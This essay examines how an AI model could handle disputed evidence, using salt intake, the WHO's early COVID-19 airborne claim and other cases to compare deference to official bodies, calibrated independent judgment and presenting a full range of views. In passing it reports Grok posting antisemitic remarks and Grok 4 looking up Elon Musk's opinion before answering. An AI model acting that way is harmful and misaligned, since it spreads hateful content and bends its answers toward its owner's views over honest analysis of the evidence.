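> The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 g of salt a day (2,000 mg of sodium), and the American limit is slightly higher. The average adult eats about twice the WHO limit. Eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and in the studies that measured sodium most carefully, heart disease became more common as intake rose. If you eat a lot of salty food, cutting down will probably do you good. A minority of researchers think that 3 to 5 g of sodium a day is safe for healthy people and that eating less may be harmful. Many specialists distrust their main study because it estimated each person's intake from one urine sample. Trials haven't yet shown whether going from moderate to low intake prevents heart attacks. I can explain the minority's case in more detail if you like.

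The dissenters' own view takes up 26 of the 142 words, or 18%. Nobody can say whether that is the right share. A proportional share would be 7 words if they were 5% of specialists, or 47 words based on the count of papers up to 2014.

The sentence about trials describes a gap in the evidence, which both camps could accept, so a rule that divides space among views can't assign it a share. It is probably the most useful sentence in the answer for a reader who already eats only 3 g of sodium.

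## The case for letting the assistant weigh the evidence itself

An assistant that weighs the evidence itself would start from that gap in the trials. It would read the studies, judge how good they are and tell the user how likely a claim is to be true, even if an official body puts it differently. It would still report what the WHO recommends, since the user may sensibly trust the WHO more than a chatbot, but treat the recommendation as one piece of evidence.

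Official advice often answers a slightly different question from the user's. An agency writes one rule for a whole population, keeps it simple enough to follow and revises it every few years. A person already at 3 g who reads "Everyone should stay below 2 g" can't tell from it how sure anybody is that they would benefit from cutting back.

The usual standard for such judgments is calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims an assistant calls 70% likely turn out to be true. But an assistant can be perfectly calibrated without reading a single study. If majorities of experts are right nine times in ten, it only has to give every majority view a 90% chance. To add anything to what the majority already says, it has to tell which majorities are wrong.

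Suppose it sides against the majority with probability $h$ when the majority is wrong and with probability $f$ when the majority is right. Its error rate is

$$0.9f + 0.1(1-h),$$

which is lower than the 10% it would get by always deferring only if $h$ is more than nine times $f$. The consensus position's arithmetic demanded the same ratio of readers. An assistant that catches half of the mistaken majorities and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones has an error rate of 9.5%, so it has barely gained anything. Giving odds makes a wrong call less damaging than picking a side, but the assistant still needs good judgment, and whether current models have it is a matter for experiments.

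### What Anthropic, xAI and the White House ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, comes closest to this position. Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Anthropic considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

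The document also calls for restraint. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting those views. On political and social topics, Claude should by default offer balanced information, and present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Anthropic doesn't say how good a "good reason" to disagree with experts has to be, and the salt question depends mostly on that. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

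xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the instructions for its assistant Grok in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" unprompted. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that they described Grok as "extremely skeptical". They also warned it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July, according to Fortune (2025), xAI went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The new version also encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.

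Grok was soon posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the line about political incorrectness from the instructions for Grok's account on X. The instructions for Grok 4, released the same week, had a similar line, which by 13 July required empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. xAI blamed the episode on a different sentence, about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this sentence is not in the history of the published instructions, so what xAI publishes may not be exactly what Grok receives.

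The American government uses similar language in its purchasing rules. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer to the public.

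*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply this. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for the instructions that tell a model what to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The guidance contains no test for deciding whether an answer is true, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

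Anthropic ties Claude's confidence to the evidence, so Claude can be more or less confident than an official body. xAI told Grok in advance which sources to distrust, so Grok discounts a newspaper's sound judgments as much as its bad ones. That would hardly matter in the dispute over salt, where the two sides argue in medical journals. The executive order doesn't mention official bodies or expert consensus. Whether it would require a model to mention that dispute depends on whether PURE counts as "reliable information", which the specialists dispute.

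### When the WHO said COVID-19 was not airborne

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall to the ground within about a meter, and through contaminated surfaces. People who believed this washed their hands and kept their distance but had little reason to open a window.

An assistant could already have seen a problem. In its scientific brief the WHO put the line between droplets and lighter, airborne particles at 5 to 10 micrometers. Textbook physics gives the speed at which a small drop falls through still air:

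$$v = \frac{\rho g d^2}{18\mu},$$

where $d$ is the drop's diameter, $\rho$ the density of water, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ the viscosity of air. A 10-micrometer drop falls at about 3 mm a second and needs about eight minutes to reach the floor from mouth height. Drops fall that far within a few seconds only when they are around 100 micrometers across. Eleven days before the WHO's post, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had also published a laboratory experiment in which the virus survived in airborne particles for the full three hours of the test.

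None of this showed that people were catching the disease through the air. The particles in the experiment came from a machine, and nobody knew how much virus a person had to inhale to become infected. Each patient infected two or three others on average, far fewer than with measles, which is plainly airborne. The WHO also cited an analysis of more than 75,000 Chinese cases that reported no airborne transmission, although investigators who mostly trace close contacts will mostly find infections among them. In March, an assistant should therefore have said that airborne transmission was possible and that nobody had ruled it out. "Definitely airborne" would have turned out to be correct, but the evidence did not yet justify that certainty.

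By summer the evidence was better. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in May that 53 of the 61 people at a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March were ill or fell ill afterward, and that two died. An infected diner at a restaurant in Guangzhou had apparently passed the virus to families at neighboring tables, and researchers found little contact between them in the video footage. On 6 July Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognize airborne transmission. An assistant could by then have said that the virus probably spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but not what share of infections happened this way. Even the choir outbreak was ambiguous, because the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks.

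Three days later the WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range airborne spread in such rooms. In April 2021 it said the virus could travel more than a meter through the air, and that December it used the word "airborne" on its page about transmission. In April 2024 it published new terminology, developed with other health agencies, that drops the old size limit and uses "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of any size.

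The quarrel was partly about the word "airborne". In hospitals, it described diseases such as measles that call for special rooms and tight-fitting masks, and masks were scarce in March 2020. But the WHO's post went to the general public, who would have taken it to mean they couldn't catch the virus from the air in a room.

This is a strong case for calibration and a weaker one for contradicting official bodies. The WHO's worst mistake in March was its certainty, and an assistant could have avoided that without knowing the answer. The example also suffers from selection bias, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. On the day of the WHO's post, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19. Enthusiasts relied heavily on a non-randomized French study of 36 patients. In June a British trial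 with more than 4,000 patients found that the drug didn't reduce deaths. An assistant with good judgment would have distrusted the French study, but one that simply favored challenges to orthodoxy might have recommended the drug.

### Where a proof can settle the matter

Mathematics has a much clearer example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Most specialists expected the conjecture to be true.

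In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it. So for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arrangements with more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for arbitrarily large $n$. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

In April a calibrated assistant would have called the conjecture unproved but probably true, which would have been reasonable, though wrong. In June it should have called the conjecture false, although nearly everything in its training data contradicted that. An assistant that estimated support by counting papers would have taken years to reach that answer. Mathematicians changed their minds quickly, because anyone with the training can check each step of a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. So even here the expert consensus would have misled people only briefly once the proof was out.

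Medicine has no such check. The closest thing for salt would be a randomized trial that compares 3 g of sodium a day with 2 g, and some rough arithmetic shows why nobody has run one. Suppose that 1% of people have a heart attack or similar event each year, which is close to the rate in PURE, and that the lower intake cuts this risk by 18%, the figure from the pooled 24-hour studies. Over five years, $p_1 = 5\%$ of one group and $p_2 = 4.1\%$ of the other would have an event. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

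$$n = \frac{10.5\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, or roughly 22,500 in total. That assumes everyone keeps to the diet. If people manage only half of the intended difference, the total rises to about 94,000. Participants in the long counseling trial also fell well short of their target.

Diet researchers rely on studies that observe what people eat, and must judge how far illness, age or bad measurement explains the patterns they find. Two competent people can read the same studies and disagree, and checking each other's logic won't settle it. So an assistant's skill at mathematics is only weak evidence that it can be trusted on diet.

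### Errors at scale

AI assistants have more than a billion users. A doctor who misreads the salt studies misleads some patients, and the next doctor may make a different mistake or none. If a popular model misreads them, it can give a large part of the world the same wrong advice. Even if the model errs no more often than doctors do, patients lose the chance to notice a mistake by getting a second opinion that differs from the first.

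An assistant that defers to official bodies has this problem too. In March 2020 it would have told all its users that COVID-19 wasn't airborne. But the WHO made its mistake in public, where scientists could see it and knew whom to write to, whereas an assistant makes its mistakes in private conversations, in slightly different words each time. People outside the company can't easily tell that it has taken a position. Companies could reduce this difference by publishing their models' usual answers on major disputed questions, with the reasons.

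### A company's judgment, and a government's

Letting the assistant weigh the evidence also gives its developer some of the influence that a scientific field used to have. A panel that writes a health guideline usually publishes its evidence reviews and its members' conflicts of interest. A model's verdict comes from training that outsiders can't inspect, and even the developer may not know what shaped it. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial topic, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion first. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align itself with the company. xAI responded by telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" (The Decoder, 2025). Such an instruction probably can't make a model independent of the people who wrote it.

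Defenders of the position answer that the assistant should show its reasons so that anyone can challenge them. This protects specialists well but other people much less, since most of them can't follow the technical arguments.

Political pressure is a further worry, because whoever can decide what an assistant treats as true can change what it tells people. In early 2025, Grok 3 had instructions to avoid sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk was working for the Trump administration at the time, and VentureBeat reported fears that such a model could advance a political agenda at the expense of truth.

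The government's purchasing power could have a broader effect. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much federal buying, proposed a contract clause that required "commercial efforts" to meet the order's two principles. In June it dropped that qualifier, so contractors would have to ensure compliance. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that officials could test a model unannounced, with questions they needn't disclose unless they take action against the contractor. Such testing gives companies a reason to guess which answers officials would like. The draft text quoted by Venable (2026) also forbids introducing ideological judgments through the documents a model retrieves, so a disagreement over which sources an assistant may consult could become a contract dispute.

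Governments can pressure official bodies too, so the consensus position is less safe than it looks, even though anyone can compare an assistant's answer with the WHO's guideline. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, contradicting many large studies and nearly all specialists. An assistant that repeated its own country's health agency would have passed this on to American parents. The evidence and the expert consensus agreed in that case, so an assistant following either would have had to contradict the agency.

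### A salt answer with odds

An assistant that followed this position might write:

> If you eat a lot of salty food, cutting down will almost certainly do you good. The average adult eats about 4.3 g of sodium a day (11 g of salt), and I think there's about an 85% chance that cutting that to 3 g lowers the risk of heart disease. I'm less sure about going from 3 g to 2 g, which I'd say has a 60% chance of helping a healthy person, a 30% chance of making no real difference and a 10% chance of doing harm. The World Health Organization advises everyone to stay below 2 g, which I think is firmer than the evidence supports. Some researchers believe that less than 3 g is dangerous, but their main study measured sodium poorly, and better measurements don't show the same pattern. No large trial has compared these intakes. If you have a medical condition or take regular medication, your doctor can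 advise you on what limit suits you.

This is the most useful of the answers so far for someone at 3 g, who can decide whether a 60% chance of some benefit is worth the effort. The reader can also see clearly where the assistant disagrees with the WHO.

The percentages are the weak point. They are illustrative, and another careful reader of the same studies could easily say 45% or 75% instead of 60%. Checking whether an assistant is calibrated takes hundreds of questions whose answers later become known, and the choice between 3 g and 2 g may never be settled. The reader would have to trust that an assistant with a good record on settled questions is equally good on unsettled ones.

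## The case for showing the full range of defensible views

Readers don't have to trust the assistant's judgment about which defensible view is right if it sets out each one with its best evidence and lets them decide. On salt, they would get the PURE researchers' whole argument and the reasons most specialists reject it. On whether vaccines cause autism, they would still get one view, because only one is defensible.

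An assistant that shows the full range of defensible views gives each one as many words as a fair explanation takes, though it can still say when few specialists hold a view. Under due weight, a view held by 5% of specialists would get 5% of the answer.

### Mill and Longino

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a society loses something whenever it silences an opinion. The opinion may be true, or it may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is plainly false, people who never have to answer it forget the grounds for their own belief and hold it as a prejudice. The salt debate best fits the case of partial truth. PURE's J-curve is probably an artifact, but the dissenters are right about the missing trial, and readers are most likely to learn of that gap from them.

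Mill was writing about censorship, but when an assistant omits the PURE study, anyone can still find the paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. So his argument applies to assistants only to the extent that people stop looking elsewhere.

The philosopher Helen Longino gave a more specific reason in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people who all share an assumption rarely notice it. In the dispute over salt, each camp is better at finding the other's weak point than its own. Outside critics attacked the PURE team's assumption that a single morning urine sample could stand in for a person's usual diet. Dissenters attack the official bodies' assumption that whatever lowers blood pressure also prevents heart attacks, even in people who already eat little salt.

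In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino asks scientific communities to provide places for criticism, respond to it, judge it by public standards and treat qualified participants as intellectual equals. Dissenters have to respond to criticism too, so someone who keeps repeating a refuted objection has a weaker claim to a hearing. One test an assistant could use when deciding whether to include a view is whether its defenders have responded to criticism.

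### Scientists who agree too soon

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which a group of scientists does worse because its members agree too quickly. It belongs to network epistemology, which Zollman (2025) defines as the study of how social networks affect the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. The model works like this:

1. Each researcher starts with a random opinion about how often each of two treatments works.
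2. In every round, each researcher gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they currently think is better. Nobody tries the other one out of curiosity.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to, and update their estimates.
4. After 10,000 rounds, the group has succeeded if everyone has settled on the better treatment.

A researcher's opinion of a treatment consists of two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like imaginary past successes and failures. After $s$ successes in $n$ patients, the estimated success rate is

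$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

A researcher working alone might start with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ for treatment A, an estimated cure rate of 25%, and $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ for treatment B, an estimated 75%. A actually cures 80% of patients and B cures 75%. She prescribes B, gets the results she expected, and never learns that A is better. If one colleague reported 800 cures among 1,000 patients on A, her estimate for A would rise to 801/1,004, or about 80%, and she would switch, so in this case more communication helps.

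The problem arises when the treatments are almost equally good. In Zollman's simulations they differed by one cure per 1,000 patients, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16, so the better treatment can easily look worse for a while. If everyone sees every result, they may all drop it at once, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If the researchers are connected in a ring, so that each hears only from two neighbors, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is probably still using the better treatment when its results improve. Zollman found that researchers in a ring reached the right answer more often than those who saw every result.

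Stubborn researchers protected the group in much the same way. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, the group often hadn't agreed on anything after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore recommends "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

An assistant that gives everyone the same summary resembles the fully connected group, because if it leaves PURE out, it does so for everyone at once.

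### The ulcer story and what the simulations leave out

Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. By the late nineteenth century, doctors had proposed both bacteria and excess acid as causes. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. As Zollman tells it, researchers believed him and abandoned the bacterial explanation for decades. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a culture of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

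Palmer's study may not have led doctors to abandon the bacterial theory of ulcers, as the story claims. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". The bacterial theory had almost disappeared before Palmer published. Earlier researchers had failed to replicate its main findings, an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress. The three philosophers also doubt that there are good examples to replace this one, since a misleading result that reaches everyone also reaches the people who can spot the flaw.

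The corrected history still supports showing the full range of defensible views. In 1953, an assistant that divided space by counting papers would have given bacteria about 7 words in a 300-word answer on the causes of ulcers. One that showed every defensible view would have given them a few sentences. But it would also have had to give the same space to many other theories, so readers would have found the correct explanation among many wrong ones. One history of the subject distinguishes eight supposed causes, including inborn weakness and an "ulcer personality".

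One problem with Zollman's model is that the ring's advantage depends on the size of the group and the gap between the treatments. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports simulations that varied both. In groups of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points when the treatments differed by 1 point instead of 0.1, and it almost vanished at 3 points. Larger groups hardly benefited from the ring even with Zollman's original gap. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

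The ring helps only when few researchers, little data and nearly equal treatments make learning hard. Nobody can know in advance whether a real field is in that situation. Rosenstock and colleagues think collecting more data, or having researchers test the option they doubt, is better than making researchers talk less. But they accept that temporary disagreement helps, and this result holds across many versions of the model.

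Salt probably falls in the narrow range where learning is hard, because any difference between the effects of 2 g and 3 g of sodium is small and a decisive trial would need tens of thousands of people. But most people who ask an assistant about salt aren't researchers, and what they eat doesn't test any hypothesis. The argument is much stronger for answers to scientists and people who decide which trials to fund than for answers to patients.

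### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, looks at the public rather than a small research group. Language models tend to produce text near the center of their training data. One can picture everything worth knowing about a subject as a bell curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In Peterson's simulation, people can pay full price to learn from the whole curve or pay less for an AI version with thin tails. What they learn becomes part of the public knowledge that the next generation starts with.

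People in the model will make an extra effort to seek out the tails if they think the tails are valuable. But each generation judges what there is to know by what the previous one preserved, as The Decoder explains, so people gradually become less aware of what they are missing.

Peterson's main result is that a 20% discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. The comparison is with AI at full price, not with a world without AI. He measures the gap between the true curve $p$ and the public's curve $q$ by the Hellinger distance,

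$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx},$$

which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. *The Danger of AI-Generated Information*, a repost of his results, gives distances after nine generations of 0.09 with no discount, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount.

If both curves were normal distributions with the same center, a distance of 0.09 would mean that public beliefs had 83% of the true spread, 0.22 would mean 64%, and 0.40 would mean 41%.

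The simulation shows that such a collapse is possible, but not that one is happening. It also treats the whole curve as true knowledge, so every rare idea in it is worth having. In reality, most rare ideas about salt are wrong, and an assistant that presented all of them indiscriminately would include the lemon cure as well as PURE.

In other models, the outcome depends on how much people rely on AI. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), shared knowledge kept growing when AI content was moderate and people balanced self-study with asking AI. It collapsed when AI content and AI answers dominated. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) lists findings that would undermine the idea that AI depletes shared knowledge, such as AI adding to general knowledge as fast as it displaces human contributions. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is one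 example of AI adding to general knowledge.

Peterson's loop can occur without pages written by AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about those films in their own words. An assistant that later retrieves the article gets back a model's answer, and no AI detector would flag it.

However, a range of views can be preserved across assistants even if no single answer includes them all. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), similar outputs become a problem only when a few systems deliver them on a huge scale. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models, then retrained the models for ten rounds on their pooled output. The single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia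 text at first, but the group of four did best over all ten rounds. These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and predicting text isn't the same as covering views. Still, several assistants that tend to answer differently might together preserve views that none of them presents in full. That would help society more than the individual reader, who usually asks only one assistant.

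### Who decides what is reasonable

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call a model "Overton-pluralistic" if its response to a question includes every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public will accept at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

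These two tests can easily give different results. The PURE researchers' view passes the first, though few members of the public have heard of it. Sea salt and table salt contain about the same amount of sodium by weight, but many people believe that sea salt contains much less, and that belief might pass the second test. Somebody has to reject it as false before the assistant writes its answer, which is the kind of judgment readers were supposed to make for themselves.

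Misjudging which views are reasonable also does more harm under this approach than under due weight, because the assistant fully presents a view that barely qualifies and omits one that barely falls short.

A developer that privately decides which views are defensible has nearly as much influence as one whose assistant weighs the evidence. If the public decided, it would let in popular errors, and a panel of experts might leave out its own critics. Published criteria seem the least bad option. A company could require that qualified specialists hold the view, that they have published evidence for it and that they answer their critics. The PURE researchers meet all three criteria, while people who sell lemons as a cancer cure don't. Outsiders could then check the criteria and complain when the assistant misapplies them.

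A full range of views on salt includes people who think the official limit is too strict and those who think it is too lax, though the second group is easy to forget. The American Heart Association, for example, calls 1,500 mg of sodium a day the ideal limit for most adults, well below the WHO's limit.

### Letting people browse

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington would question whether a single written answer is enough, however many views it includes. In *Situating Search* (2022), they criticized a proposal by Google researchers to replace the list of search results with a language model that answers like an expert. They argue that people search for many reasons. Some want a fact, but others want to learn their way around a subject, compare sources or work out what to ask. A finished answer suits the first group but removes the steps by which the others learn.

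Bender elsewhere gives the example of a medical query that brings up a university hospital, WebMD, the television doctor Mehmet Oz and a patients' forum. Someone who sees the four links knows where each piece of information comes from, and over the years learns how far to trust each source. A blended answer hides the sources. It can also misstate what is on a page. In October 2021, Google's highlighted answer to a search about seizures was to hold the person down and put something in their mouth. The source page had listed these as things not to do.

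Mill thought that hearing opponents' arguments from one's own teachers was not enough, because only people who believe a view will defend it in earnest. An assistant is always in the teacher's position, even when it summarizes the PURE researchers fairly.

But a list of links helps only readers who open them. Ranking the links also favors some views over others, less visibly than a written answer does. A reader who opens only the PURE paper sees the J-curve but not the criticism of the study's urine samples. A short answer with a labeled link to the best statement of each view would keep much of what Shah and Bender want. Readers could go directly to the dissenters, already knowing what the critics say.

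### How to build wider coverage

Twenty pages that repeat the WHO's advice can easily crowd out the one that disputes it. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a remedy in 1998, called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). The system picks pages one at a time, and each time takes the page $d$ with the highest score

$$\lambda\,\text{Rel}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{Sim}(d,s).$$

Here $\text{Rel}$ is the page's relevance to the query $q$, $S$ is the set of pages already chosen, $\text{Sim}$ is the similarity between two pages, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much relevance counts relative to novelty.

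Suppose the system has already chosen the WHO's page, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A health department's near-copy has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.95 to the WHO's page, so it scores $0.5 \times 0.85 - 0.5 \times 0.95 = -0.05$. A page about the PURE study is less relevant, at 0.70, but its similarity is only 0.30, so it scores 0.20 and the system picks it. If $\lambda$ were above about 0.81, the system would pick the near-copy instead.

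MMR favors pages that differ from those already selected, but pages can differ without disagreeing. "Healthy adults should eat less than 2 g of sodium" and "healthy adults should not eat less than 2 g of sodium" share almost all their words. A system that measures similarity by wording or topic may treat the second as a copy of the first and skip it. It may also select a crank's page because no other page resembles it.

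Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) found in *DIVERGE* that varied pages alone don't produce varied answers. Their system first answers the question normally and lists the viewpoints in its answer. It then prompts the model for a missing viewpoint, writes a new search query for it, and ranks the results with an extended form of maximal marginal relevance that also penalizes similarity to pages from earlier rounds. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint and checks it against the original question, and then the cycle repeats.

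The researchers tested four models on two sets of 100 open-ended questions, with ten answers to each question. The results below are for GPT-5.1's answers to political and social questions. Newer OpenAI models have since replaced GPT-5.1. "Distinct claims" is the share of all claims in the ten answers that didn't closely repeat another. A language model graded quality.

| Method | Distinct claims | Quality (out of 5) |
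|---|---|---|
| Ten separate answers, no search | 43% | 4.92 |
| Ordinary RAG | 40% | 4.75 |
| RAG with MMR | 43% | 4.74 |
| Asking once for ten different answers | 76% | 4.62 |
| DIVERGE | 75% | 4.85 |

MMR barely helped, because the model kept writing much the same answer from whatever it read. Asking for ten different answers produced as much variety as DIVERGE but lost more quality, and the loss was much larger with weaker models. DIVERGE cost about 17 cents per question for ten answers, compared with 7 cents for ordinary RAG.

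But the variety is spread across ten answers, so someone who reads only one may get a single viewpoint, and possibly an odd one. An assistant would have to merge the ten to show the full range, and the study didn't test that. Hu and colleagues also warn that searching for diverse information on medical or financial questions, such as the one about salt, may expose users to inaccurate claims.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Amazon researchers Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. More evidence should make a system converge on one answer to a factual question. When the question is about opinions, such as what small business owners think of a tax, more evidence should give a more accurate picture of how opinions are spread, while preserving that spread.

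In their system, a language model splits each document by topic before it enters the search index, and labels each part with the opinion it expresses, how strongly, and what is known about the writer. They tried this on more than 10,000 documents from forums for online sellers and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels. They measured success with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For example, if all reviews are split evenly between scores of +30 and −30, but 80% of the retrieved ones score +30, then 30% of the weight has to move 60 points, for a distance of 18.

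Labeling brought the retrieved opinions 18% to 48% closer to those in the full collection. Five of the researchers' colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers about the forums and preferred the new system's answer in 79%. Splitting the documents accounted for part of the gain. The system also retrieved sellers from a narrower range of business sizes.

Agrawal and colleagues want each opinion to appear in proportion to how common it is, so their goal is closer to due weight than to showing the full range of views. They would presumably also class the salt question as factual, since sodium either harms people at 3 g a day or it doesn't. That seems right about the final answer, but it is less helpful now, while the evidence to settle the question doesn't exist. A system that settles on one answer early because it retrieved twenty copies of the same guideline hasn't reduced anyone's uncertainty.

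### Four views on salt in one answer

A full-range answer about how much salt a healthy adult should eat could look like this:

> Nearly all researchers agree that people who eat a lot of salt should cut down, but they disagree on how low to go. The average adult eats about 4.3 g of sodium a day (11 g of salt). Most specialists advise staying below 2 to 2.3 g of sodium a day, because salt raises blood pressure and the studies that measured sodium best found more heart disease at higher intakes. The American Heart Association suggests 1.5 g as the ideal limit for most adults, because blood pressure keeps falling as people eat less sodium. Some experts think nobody knows whether going below 2.3 g helps, since no large trial has compared low with moderate intake. A minority of researchers think 3 to 5 g is safest. They argue that the body needs some sodium, so too little should do harm, and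 in their study of 100,000 people, those who ate less than 3 g had more deaths and heart disease than those who ate 4 to 6 g. Critics reply that the study estimated intake from one urine sample from each person, and that some people may have eaten little salt because they were already ill. If you have a medical condition or take regular medication, your doctor can advise you on a suitable limit.

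The minority's own case now has 54 words, about twice as many as in the proportional answer, and a reader can follow it. But the whole answer is 209 words, two and a half times as long as the one that gave only the consensus. Salt is also an easy case because there are only four views to cover. Covering the eight supposed causes of ulcers at 60 words each would have taken 480 words.

The larger drawback is that the answer is less clear. Four bullet points risk false balance because they look like four equal camps, even though the first begins with "most specialists". They also exaggerate the disagreement, because someone can support the official limit and still admit that no trial has tested it. And a person who eats 3 g of sodium gets no advice on what to do, so they have to decide for themselves how much the urine samples matter.

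A dietitian preparing a talk or a researcher planning a trial would probably prefer this answer to the other three, but a shopper holding a can of soup needs only its first sentence.

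## Whether AI answers draw on fewer sources than web search

All four positions depend on the assistant finding the salt dissenters. If AI search drew only on the WHO, Wikipedia and a few famous hospitals, the assistant's choice of rule would hardly matter.

On general questions, AI search often gives the reader fewer links than a page of search results, but across many questions it cites a wide range of sites. Most services also rely less on well-known sites than Google's ordinary search does. News is the main exception. Services differ so much, and change so quickly, that an average for "AI search" is a poor guide to any one of them.

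### Measuring concentration and overlap

The usual measure of source concentration is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one site among many gets nearly all of them. For $U$ sites, where site $i$ has $x_i$ citations and the average is $\bar{x}$,

$$G = \frac{\text{sum of } |x_i - x_j| \text{ over all pairs of sites}}{U^2\,\bar{x}}.$$

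Suppose four sites get 10, 10, 20 and 60 citations, an average of 25. The six pairs of sites differ by 0, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 40, which adds up to 160. Dividing that by $4^2 \times 25$, or 400, gives an index of 0.40.

The Gini index can give odd results when there are many small sites. If the same system also cites ten little-known sites once each, the largest site's share drops from 60% to 55%, and readers have ten more sources. Yet the index rises to 0.73, because most sites now get almost no citations. Another measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of the sites' shares, so tiny sites add little to it. It falls from 0.42 to 0.35. Two researchers with the same citation data could therefore disagree about whether concentration went up or down.

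Researchers mostly compare two lists of sources using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources on both lists divided by the number of different sources on the two lists combined. Two lists of ten pages with three in common contain 17 different pages, so their similarity is 3/17, or 0.18. The similarity also depends on the lengths of the lists. If an AI answer cites four pages and all of them are among Google's ten results, the similarity is still only 0.40.

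### General questions

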